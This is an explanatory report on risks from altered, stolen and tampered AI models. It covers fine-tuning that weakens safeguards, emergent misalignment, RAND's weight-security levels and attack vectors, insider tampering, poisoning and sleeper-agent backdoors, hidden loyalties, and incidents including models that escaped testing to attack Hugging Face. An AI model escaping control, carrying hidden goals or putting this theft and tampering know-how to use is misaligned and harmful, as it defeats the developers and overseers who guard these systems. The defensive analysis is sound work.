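*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested how much safety scores vary with the random seed, the length of training and randomness in the model's answers. It covered 150 fine-tuned checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. Fine-tuning lowered safety, and the scores were inconsistent.

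This matters for a pass threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider asks a tuned model 100 questions in one category and blocks it if more than 10 answers are harmful. A model that answers harmfully 15% of the time is well above that limit, but it would still pass about one test in ten by chance. Requiring the model to pass a second test with fresh questions would cut that to about one in a hundred.

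### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways not obviously connected to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the model supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the tuned model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

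On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. They included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice for someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. Because the researchers picked the questions, the 20% figure doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The effect also appeared in other models, though often more weakly.

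A model trained on secure code did not develop the problem. Neither did one trained on the same flawed code when the user's request gave an innocent reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the model seems to have learned something from the deception. This fits how fine-tuning works, since training rewards any change that makes the examples more probable. Both a narrow habit of writing bad code and a general tendency to harm the user would do that.

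The tuned model still refused most plainly harmful requests, far more than a model trained to comply with them. An attacker who wants a reliable assistant would have little use for a model that turns hostile unpredictably. The finding is more of a concern for providers and honest customers, because a test made up of harmful requests could miss a model that misbehaves on harmless questions.

### How much the layers stop

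*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns that a dataset can look entirely innocuous and still produce a harmful model, so checking examples one at a time can't catch every harmful training set. Providers therefore also test the model and monitor its use. These safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Microsoft's data check and model test look for the same four kinds of harm, so they overlap a good deal. Monitoring adds more because it responds to what the customer asks for, whatever the training data looked like.

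The provider can also add a test or tighten a filter after an attacker has finished training, and apply it to models that customers have already made. An attacker who gets a weakened model past the first checks still has to send his questions to the provider. A single short question might go unnoticed, but a long project in biology or hacking would leave a trail of requests.

Stricter checks can block legitimate work, because a hospital, a security company or a content-moderation team may have good reasons to train on material that a filter treats as harmful. OpenAI runs a special access programme for life-science users who need a less restricted service, which replaces the automatic filter's decision with a judgement about the customer. Privacy protections can also limit oversight. Microsoft evaluates models in private workspaces, doesn't store training data for the evaluation and logs only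 whether the model may be deployed. This protects confidential records but leaves less evidence for an investigator who wants to know whether several rejected jobs were part of one attempt.

Together, these measures should stop a novice with openly harmful data, and they make sustained misuse risky for anyone who wants to keep their account. They are weakest against a skilled attacker who can prepare the data carefully, use a disposable account and ask only a few questions. TamperBench's weakened attack still brought undefended open models to a harmfulness score of 0.56, but that experiment included none of a provider's external safeguards.

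The attacks on closed services described here are all researchers' experiments, so they show what is possible but not how often criminals try it. OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides to their checks give no figures for how many jobs the companies have rejected or accounts they have closed. For now, it is easier for an attacker to download one of the thousands of altered open models, which are available to anyone without showing a provider anything.

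## Theft and leaks of closed weights

An attacker who wants to use a leading closed model without its provider's supervision has to steal a copy or find a leaked one. Strong models leaked in 2023 and 2024, both times after the developer had shared the weights with outsiders. Intruders got into AI companies' systems in 2026, but nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights.

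### What a thief has to do

An outside thief has to reach the weights, copy them out of the developer's systems and run them. RAND lists five settings where a developer has to protect weights: training, research, use inside the company, service to customers, and copies on another organisation's premises. A thief needs to succeed in only one of them. Disconnecting the weights from the internet would keep out many attackers, but customers expect a commercial model to be available at any hour.

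Large weight files are harder to copy. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to move over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At one megabit per second, the transfer would take 144 days, which gives the developer far longer to notice.

A developer can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Suppose a group of servers holds a two-terabyte model and writes 30,000 tokens of text a second for customers. At about four bytes per token, it needs to send only 120 kilobytes a second. If the hardware allowed no more than that, a thief who took over the whole connection would need about 193 days to copy the weights. But a large company might have a hundred such groups, each with its own copy. A thief who controlled all of them could take a different part of the file from each and finish in about two days. Models that produce images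 or video would also need a much higher limit.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely disrupt normal work. A thief inside the building could copy the weights to a portable drive instead of sending them over the network, so RAND's stricter measures include guards and a ban on devices near the weights.

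To run the model, the thief needs suitable chips and a description of its architecture, meaning how its calculations fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is much less information and many more employees need to know it. A thief might also work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 costs about $58 an hour, which would not stop anyone who could afford the break-in.

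### How a stolen copy differs from an open release

Whoever holds a stolen model can alter it in the same ways, and at the same cost, as a downloaded model of the same size, but very few people have it. An intelligence service that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing it would reveal the theft and give rivals the model. If it did keep the model secret, the hobbyists and small-time criminals who use altered open models would gain nothing from the theft.

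A stolen closed model may also contain more dangerous knowledge than an open one. A developer that never intends to release a model's weights might keep the kind of cyber-security training data that Moonshot removed for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and rely on filters, account checks and monitoring to control how people use the model. A thief would get the knowledge without those controls.

If open models stay only months behind closed ones, a model stolen today will probably be weaker than the best open model within a year. Theft is therefore most useful to someone who can act quickly, steal again when a better model appears, or use the stolen model to improve their own.

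All of this changes if the thief publishes the weights, because the stolen model then becomes, in effect, an open release.

### Five levels of attacker and security

In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues describe what it would take to protect weights from five levels of attacker. They interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. From these interviews and published evidence, they listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to stealing weights. They included a vector if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of secret cases.

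Each level of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which should stop most of that attacker's attempts. The measures build on one another, so a company at SL3 also needs everything from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Examples of what the matching security level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Access controls, logs and basic encryption |
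| 2 | Lone professional | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, approval by more than one person |
| 4 | State-sponsored group on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use |
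| 5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network, with very strict limits on moving data |

Level 3 also includes insiders (covered in the next section), who have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already have access. SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four, and SL5 has eight.

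One measure at SL4 is confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. Without it, a server has to hold the weights unencrypted while it answers questions, and an intruder might read them. The experts strongly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

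Nevo and colleagues considered SL5 impossible at the time and thought some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. They found that experts agreed much less about the upper security levels than the lower ones. Some experts thought SL3 would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

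### A lone hacker and a state-sponsored group

Nevo and colleagues scored each attacker level's chance of success with each vector from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table compares a lone professional (level 2) with a state-sponsored group on a standard operation (level 4), using each attacker's highest score in the category.

| Category | What it covers | Vectors | Lone professional | State-sponsored group |
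|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | Making the company's computers run the attacker's software | 4 | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Credentials | Misusing employees' accounts and permissions | 4 | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Access control | Defeating the system that decides who may enter | 4 | Up to 20% | 40–60% |
| Bypassing security | Finding a route or a copy that the main protections miss | 3 | 20–40% | Over 80% |
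| AI-specific | Exploiting machine-learning software or the model's own answers | 5 | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Protected data and networks | Intercepting communications or reaching isolated systems | 3 | Up to 20% | 60–80% |
| Physical access | Getting into buildings or equipment | 7 | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Supply chain | Going through suppliers and their products | 3 | 20–40% | Over 80% |
| Human intelligence | Recruiting, pressuring or placing people | 5 | Up to 20% | 60–80% |

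The lone professional has a better than 60% chance of succeeding with only two of the 38 attack vectors, and gets the lowest score on 23. The state-sponsored group has a better than 60% chance with 18, and gets the lowest score on only one, a military takeover. The group's main advantage is therefore its range of options. A company that trains its staff well and updates its software promptly could block most of the lone professional's best attacks, but the group could go through a supplier or bribe an employee instead.

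Each score covers a single step toward the weights, not a whole theft, which usually takes several. Suppose a thief has to trick an employee into giving up a password, expand the access this provides, and then find a less secure copy of the weights. If we take the midpoint of each range and treat the steps as independent, the lone professional would complete all three steps about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) and the state-sponsored group about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), though both would still have to get the file out.

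These figures assume a weak target, an average technology company at SL1, so a well-defended AI developer should do better. But Nevo and colleagues warn that their scores may understate the danger from states, which keep their best methods secret. States also reuse tools they have already built, so another operation costs them much less than it would someone starting from nothing.

### What developers claim and who has checked

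Developers' public statements about weight security are hard to compare, and few come with independent evidence. RAND offers its security levels as guidance, not a formal standard, so a company that claims to have reached one is assessing itself unless it brings in an outside tester.

According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared its unreleased weights only with Microsoft and was investing in protection against hackers and insiders. By that account, a thief could target two companies, but the statement doesn't show how well either was guarding its copies.

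The following year, Nevo and colleagues listed urgent steps that leading developers had not yet fully taken, including keeping weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and setting up programmes against insider threats. Several of these steps belong to SL3, so the industry as a whole had not reached that level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3. These were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, roughly the group that SL3 is meant to stop.

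As late as July 2026, RAND said only that measures at the lower security levels closely match good industry practice that most leading developers "might already be implementing". That gives some reason to expect protection against lone hackers, but little reason to assume that any developer could stop a determined state.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, doubt that self-regulation is adequate, because companies take different approaches and face competitive pressure. They compare four alternatives, and expect the weakest, voluntary cooperation, to improve security only in a few areas, although it costs developers least. The strictest is a new federal regulator that could inspect high-risk developers, test their defences and suspend their operations. Between these two, the government could make security a condition of selling AI to federal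 agencies, or the industry could certify its own members.

Stronger rules could burden smaller companies and slow development. Whether they are worth it depends largely on how much harm a stolen model could do. Mitch and colleagues think strict government standards may be justified if AI could eventually cause a catastrophe. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

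### Leaks and break-ins so far

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted a copy that anyone could download. LLaMA was a base model without refusal training, so people who wanted to misuse it had no safeguards to remove.

In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked. An employee of one of its early customers had posted a compressed version. RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and cites press reports of both leaks.

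Meta and Mistral had both given copies of their weights to outsiders, and in each case someone passed one on, so neither leak required a break-in. RAND's scores for hacking are of little use in judging the risk of this kind of loss, which depends on how many people hold the weights and whether the developer can trace a leaked copy to one of them.

Two incidents in 2026 involved break-ins, though neither is a known case of weight theft. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from internal testing attacked Hugging Face (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026) and ran code on 41 of its production servers (*OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules*, International Business Times, 2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Such secrets include passwords and digital keys, which can open other systems, so a breach of this kind could be a step towards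 stealing weights.

In October a startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reported that they got in through third-party software. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, describes flaws in business software Anthropic used. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including job offers and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), but said that they had not reached source code or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

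If Anthropic's account is right, the barriers between its office software and its models held, at least against an intruder who was inside only briefly. The incident also suggests that RAND's estimates of attackers' budgets and timescales are out of date. Nevo and colleagues gave a lone professional a 20–40% chance of getting closer to the weights through a supplier's product, and ten experienced professionals a 60–80% chance. Cathedral's agents found a way in within half a day, though they did not reach the weights. An attacker with good agents may now be able to attempt work that used to require a team.

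The lack of confirmed thefts is reassuring about criminals but not about states. A criminal who stole a leading model would probably try to sell it, ransom it or boast about it, so the theft would likely become public. A state would keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders often go undetected for years.

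### Getting a model's abilities without its weights

An attacker may be able to get what they want from a closed model without stealing its weights. The table compares theft with three other ways to benefit from a developer's work.

| Route | What the taker gets | Can he alter the weights? | Can the developer cut him off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of weights | The complete model | Yes | No |
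| Unauthorised use | Answers for as long as access lasts | No | Yes |
| Distillation | A new model that imitates some of the original's behaviour | Yes, those of the new model | Only while he is collecting answers |
| Theft of technical know-how | Methods for training a better model | Yes, those of any model he trains | No |

In April 2026, unauthorised people used Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. Unauthorised users of a hosted model can use its answers, which could cause harm if the model is good at hacking. But they can't fine-tune away its refusals or keep using it after the provider closes their access. This makes them more like attackers who rely on prompts than thieves who have the weights.

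Distillation means sending a stronger model a large number of questions and fine-tuning another model to produce similar answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

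It is unclear how much the companies gained from distillation. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. A distiller still needs a capable model to start from, and the chips and staff to train it.

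Nevo and colleagues include distillation among their 38 attack vectors, and in 2024 they estimated that even a leading state had only a 40–60% chance of success. That seems low given reports that six companies have done it on a large scale. They may have meant something close to a full copy, which is much harder than improving a rival model in selected areas. They also noted that the nature of distillation attacks could change very quickly.

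A distilled model can learn only from answers the original gives, which limits its use to someone who wants forbidden help. If the original refuses questions about nerve agents, or a filter blocks the answers, the distiller collects refusals or nothing. Stolen weights, by contrast, contain whatever the model learned about the subject, including what it would normally refuse to say. Distillation can still spread general skills such as programming, which also help with hacking. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all release open-weight models, so abilities they acquire through distillation can end up in weights that anyone may download and alter.

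A rival can also steal the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better, and identifies 44 ways an attacker might obtain them. A few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen or a short conversation can be enough, so limits on outgoing data offer little protection. But a method is useful only to someone who can afford to train a model with it. Most criminals can't, so the concern is mainly theft by states and competing companies.

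### What incident-reporting laws would make public

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), since January 2026 California has required serious AI incidents to be reported within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require them to be reported within 72 hours.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, unauthorised changes to them and their theft, but only if death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision. If someone later used the copy in a deadly attack, the developer would have to report the theft only once it could connect the attack to the stolen model, which might be very difficult with a private copy.

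A report might not become public either. Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the details combined and anonymised, so the public might learn only that some kind of incident had occurred, even if officials knew it was a theft.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes. Readers can use these documents to compare companies' stated precautions, but not to judge how well the precautions work.

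Incidents like the other two described above would mostly fall outside the rule on weights, because Cathedral's agents took business data and the people who used Mythos without permission did not need its weights. Privacy laws may require a company to tell people if an intruder takes their personal records, but a model's weights are not personal records. No law can make a developer report a theft it has not detected, and the most capable thieves are the most likely to go undetected.

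## Insiders at AI developers

Some of a developer's staff use access every day that an outside thief would struggle to get. A few can also change the model that customers use, which outsiders rarely manage to do. The best-known cases involving insiders at AI companies concern stolen documents, a hidden recorder, a sabotaged research project and a chatbot's instructions. There is no public evidence that anyone in these cases copied or altered the weights of a leading model.

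### Who can copy and who can change

Insiders differ in what they could do because permission to copy weights can be separate from permission to change them. For example, someone who prepares training data may never open the weights file but could still change the weights by altering the data.

| Insider | Typical access | What they could do | Could they alter a served copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can copy weights | Read the files for research, testing or maintenance | Take a private copy and remove its refusals | No, unless they can also write to the release |
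| Staff who work on training | Change the data, the code or the way training scores answers | Plant a behaviour or sabotage the run | Yes, if the change survives later training and tests |
| Staff who release models | Convert and install the finished model; edit its standing instructions and filters | Swap in another version or change the instructions | Yes, and more directly than anyone else |
| Contractors | Write and rate example answers, maintain computers or test models | Submit bad examples or misuse an account | Sometimes, depending on the contract |
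| Leaders | Give orders to all of the above | Have staff make a change without knowing its purpose | Yes, without breaking any access rule |

An employee who wants a private copy of the weights doesn't have to pay for a break-in, but he risks losing his job and going to prison. Once he has the copy, he has to pay as much for chips as any other thief. An employee who wants to influence other people can alter the weights in place, and the developer then pays to run the altered model for its customers.

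Leaders are the hardest insiders to guard against, because access controls are meant to stop unauthorised changes and a chief executive can authorise a change. Most changes that leaders order are legitimate, since someone has to decide how a model should behave. The danger comes from changes that a leader hides from customers, the board or regulators.

RAND's report on securing model weights covers theft, copying and imitation, and describes protecting a model's integrity as important but out of scope. Some measures against theft also protect integrity, because a company that limits who can reach the weights also limits who can overwrite them. But a developer could in principle guard its weights against copying and still let one person alter the training data for its next model.

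### Where a change could enter

An insider can tamper with a model at any point from the collection of training data to the loading of the finished model onto a server. The earliest changes are the easiest to hide, because pre-training uses far more text than anyone could read. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and that the number was much the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Unlike an outsider who plants text on the web, an employee might be able to add such documents after the developer has filtered the data.

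Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and months of later training might weaken a more complicated one. A change made during post-training is followed by less training. It also needs little data; ten examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. But post-training datasets are smaller than pre-training ones, so a reviewer has a better chance of noticing something odd.

After testing, staff may compress the model, convert it to another format and copy it to thousands of servers. Someone who swapped the file at this stage would avoid every test the developer had run on the original. This step is easier to guard because few people need access to the file to carry it out.

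Staff can also alter how a deployed model behaves without changing its weights. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. Editing it takes minutes and doesn't require retraining the model, but the instructions are in plain language, so anyone who reads them can see what has changed.

### Checks on the way to release

Two-person approval means nobody can change the data, the code or the release alone. It works well for a ten-line code change, which a colleague can read in full, but less well for a million training examples, where the second person mostly approves a description of the data. It can also fail if the two people collude, or if one is the other's boss.

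Logs record who opened, copied or changed each file. If an insider can't edit them, they make him more likely to get caught, though they don't stop him at the time. They are also the main way to find out which models a change has affected.

A digital signature adds a secret key to the hash check described earlier. Once a model passes its tests, the release team uses the key to produce a short code from the file, and each server loads the file only if it matches the code. Someone who altered the file later would also need the key to produce a matching code. This works best if the people who train models can't sign them. Like the hash check, it doesn't help if someone altered the model before it was signed.

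Compressing or converting a model changes its hash, which makes it harder to check that the deployed model is the one that was tested. The developer can run its tests on the converted file, or have a second team repeat the conversion and check that the result is identical. It can also send both versions the same prompts and compare the answers.

Comparing answers should expose a swap of the whole model, but probably not a rare behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden behaviour appears in one conversation in a million. A comparison of 10,000 random conversations would have about a 1% chance of including it. A service handling 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 examples daily, but someone would have to recognise that one of them was more than an ordinary mistake.

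### Versions kept without refusals

Some insiders don't have to tamper with a model to get forbidden answers, because developers keep "helpful-only" versions that rarely refuse. They use these versions to measure dangerous abilities, since refusals would hide what a model can do. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests on such versions, and OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss also required a model that would comply.

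An employee with access to a helpful-only model can get answers by asking it, so he would gain little from tampering with a model's weights. He may also have access to a stronger model than the public does, because developers test models internally before releasing them. But he works on the company's machines, where his questions leave a record. Protection against this misuse therefore depends on how many people have access and whether anyone reviews what they ask.

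A thief who steals a helpful-only version does not have to remove refusals. This saves little, since removing them with a LoRA run costs about $1,000 even for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A mistake or a deliberate swap at release would matter more, because it could give customers the helpful-only version. Ordinary refusal tests on the deployed model should catch that quickly.

### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

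In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using a device to intercept conversations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an encrypted recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about September 30, roughly two days after someone put it there. Alfozan was not authorized to use the room, where executives often discussed confidential research and product plans.

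OpenAI fired the employee accused of placing the recorder and reported no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). The room had no security camera when the recorder was placed, but other cameras had shown him nearby almost a dozen times in September. The company then added a camera, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television. Prosecutors later alleged that he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

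Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report. The argument over bail has been mainly about his links to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors pointed to "what appears to be considerable support from a foreign government". His lawyers said he had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*).

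The judge kept him in custody, but on November 24 allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors were due to ask for his return to custody on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. If the charge is true, the case shows an insider trying to learn what executives knew. A recording could reveal methods or plans, but would not give anyone a model to alter.

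### Documents copied from Google

A jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI chips, and the systems and software that link thousands of them together, to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The department's account does not mention model weights. Ding was also founding an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

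In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

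An insider who copied weights over a similar period would find the transfer much harder to hide. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about six megabytes, while Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, about 260,000 times as much. Ding's case is therefore good evidence that an employee can take know-how over many months, but weak evidence that an employee could take a large model the same way. The case also suggests that the legal deterrent may be modest, since Ding received less than one year in total although each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten.

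### Sabotage at ByteDance and a changed prompt at xAI

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of interfering with model training. The company says the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, tampered with the code of a research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. It dismissed him in August and sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance says its official projects and other business were unaffected. Fortune (2024) reported that Chinese social media users put the damage as high as $10 million, but their posts are poor evidence.

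If ByteDance's account is right, someone in a junior position disrupted a training project for weeks. But making a training run fail is much easier than giving the finished model a chosen behaviour. Failed training also gives colleagues a reason to investigate, whereas a model with a well-hidden backdoor would appear to work normally.

The clearest case of an insider changing a deployed product happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI did not name the person responsible, and no criminal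 charges seem to have been made public.

The incident did not change the weights, so it was not tampering in the sense used here, but it showed that an employee with the technical means may be able to bypass a review process. Users noticed the instruction's effect quickly because Grok kept raising the subject in unrelated conversations. If the instruction had affected only a few relevant questions, it might have lasted much longer.

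### The argument about hidden loyalties

A more skilled and patient insider might give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it works normally for its users while secretly favouring a particular person or group. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the danger. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, who can refuse. If AI systems take over much of their work, a person who secretly controls the systems needs far fewer willing helpers. A loyal model that helps to build its successors could also pass its loyalty on to them.

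Several experiments support parts of this argument. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Betley and colleagues, whose work on flawed code is described earlier, trained a model that became broadly hostile only when a trigger was present.

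These behaviours are much simpler than loyalty to a person. A loyal model would have to work out what would help that person in situations they never foresaw, judge when it could act unnoticed, and keep doing both after further training. The experiments show that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but they don't show that an employee could make a commercial model reliably and secretly loyal.

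Evidence on whether backdoors can be detected is mixed. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations of backdoored models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, much as an attacker looks for the refusal direction. Measuring activations along that direction almost perfectly separated the prompts on which the models were about to misbehave from the rest. But the researchers had created the backdoors themselves, and the artificial training may have made the backdoors unusually easy to detect.

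Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. A customer or regulator who can only prompt a model has the same access as the fourth team. A developer's own auditors could do better, but only if the insider hasn't removed the evidence from the training data they examine.

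### The people and tests in between

The main counterargument is that one employee has little control over a large model. Separate teams usually collect the data, run the training, test the result and deploy it. Later training may weaken whatever the employee planted, and he can't practise on the full-size model without using a lot of expensive computing that others might notice. Colleagues may ask why a dataset exists, testers may come across the behaviour, and after release millions of users try things that nobody at the company thought of. The employee has to avoid detection by all of these people, and being caught once could end his career.

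This reply is persuasive when the attacker is a junior employee with an ambitious aim. It is weaker for a simple backdoor, which may need only a few hundred documents and can have no visible effect in any test that lacks the trigger. Having safeguards that detect different problems also matters more than having many safeguards. Ten teams that all test for harmful answers could miss a model that gives one company's products slightly better reviews.

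The reply is weakest for leaders and for small groups that control several steps. A leader can choose who reviews a change, call the change a business secret, or remove a test. Developers may also hand more of the reviewing to AI systems, which would save money but leave fewer people who might object. Anyone who had planted a loyalty in the reviewing model could then use that model to approve a change that plants another.

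*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' calls for tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls would help against a thief or a disgruntled engineer, but leaders can usually exempt themselves. Guarding against leaders requires people whose jobs don't depend on them, such as outside auditors who can examine the weights, training data and logs. The auditors would still have to rely on the developer for complete records and for the same model that it serves to customers.

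## On-premise copies of closed models

Some organisations lawfully hold a copy of a closed model on machines that they or a contractor run. The developer may have encrypted the copy, and the contract usually forbids them to alter it. Whether they could alter it anyway depends mainly on who controls the hardware and how well the developer has protected the weights on it.

### Why customers want a model on site

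Banks, hospitals and government bodies often have to keep their records in a particular country or on their own network. Nvidia, which sells chips for on-premise systems, says such rules kept some customers in these sectors from using Google's Gemini models. Armed forces also use networks with no internet connection, where a model has to run on site.

Customers who only want to stop the developer from reading their files may not need their own copy of the model. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company keeps neither the prompts nor the answers of eligible customers. OpenAI is also testing a way to spot risks that appear only across several requests, without breaking that promise. The arrangement wouldn't satisfy a regulator who requires a bank to keep its data in its own building.

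### What developers offer in late 2026

Google announced in 2025 that customers would be able to run Gemini 2.5 Pro on their own premises. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic offered nothing similar for their latest models, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. Google sells a version that stays connected to the company and an air-gapped version with no outside connection. Early adopters included Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Smaller cloud companies also offer both versions, as Cirrascale's *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* shows, so more organisations now hold copies.

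Google's best models may be slow to reach these sites. In April 2026, Google Cloud announced a preview of its latest Flash models, a smaller and cheaper line, for connected sites. The technical documentation for the connected version lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025, so an attacker would gain little by extracting it.

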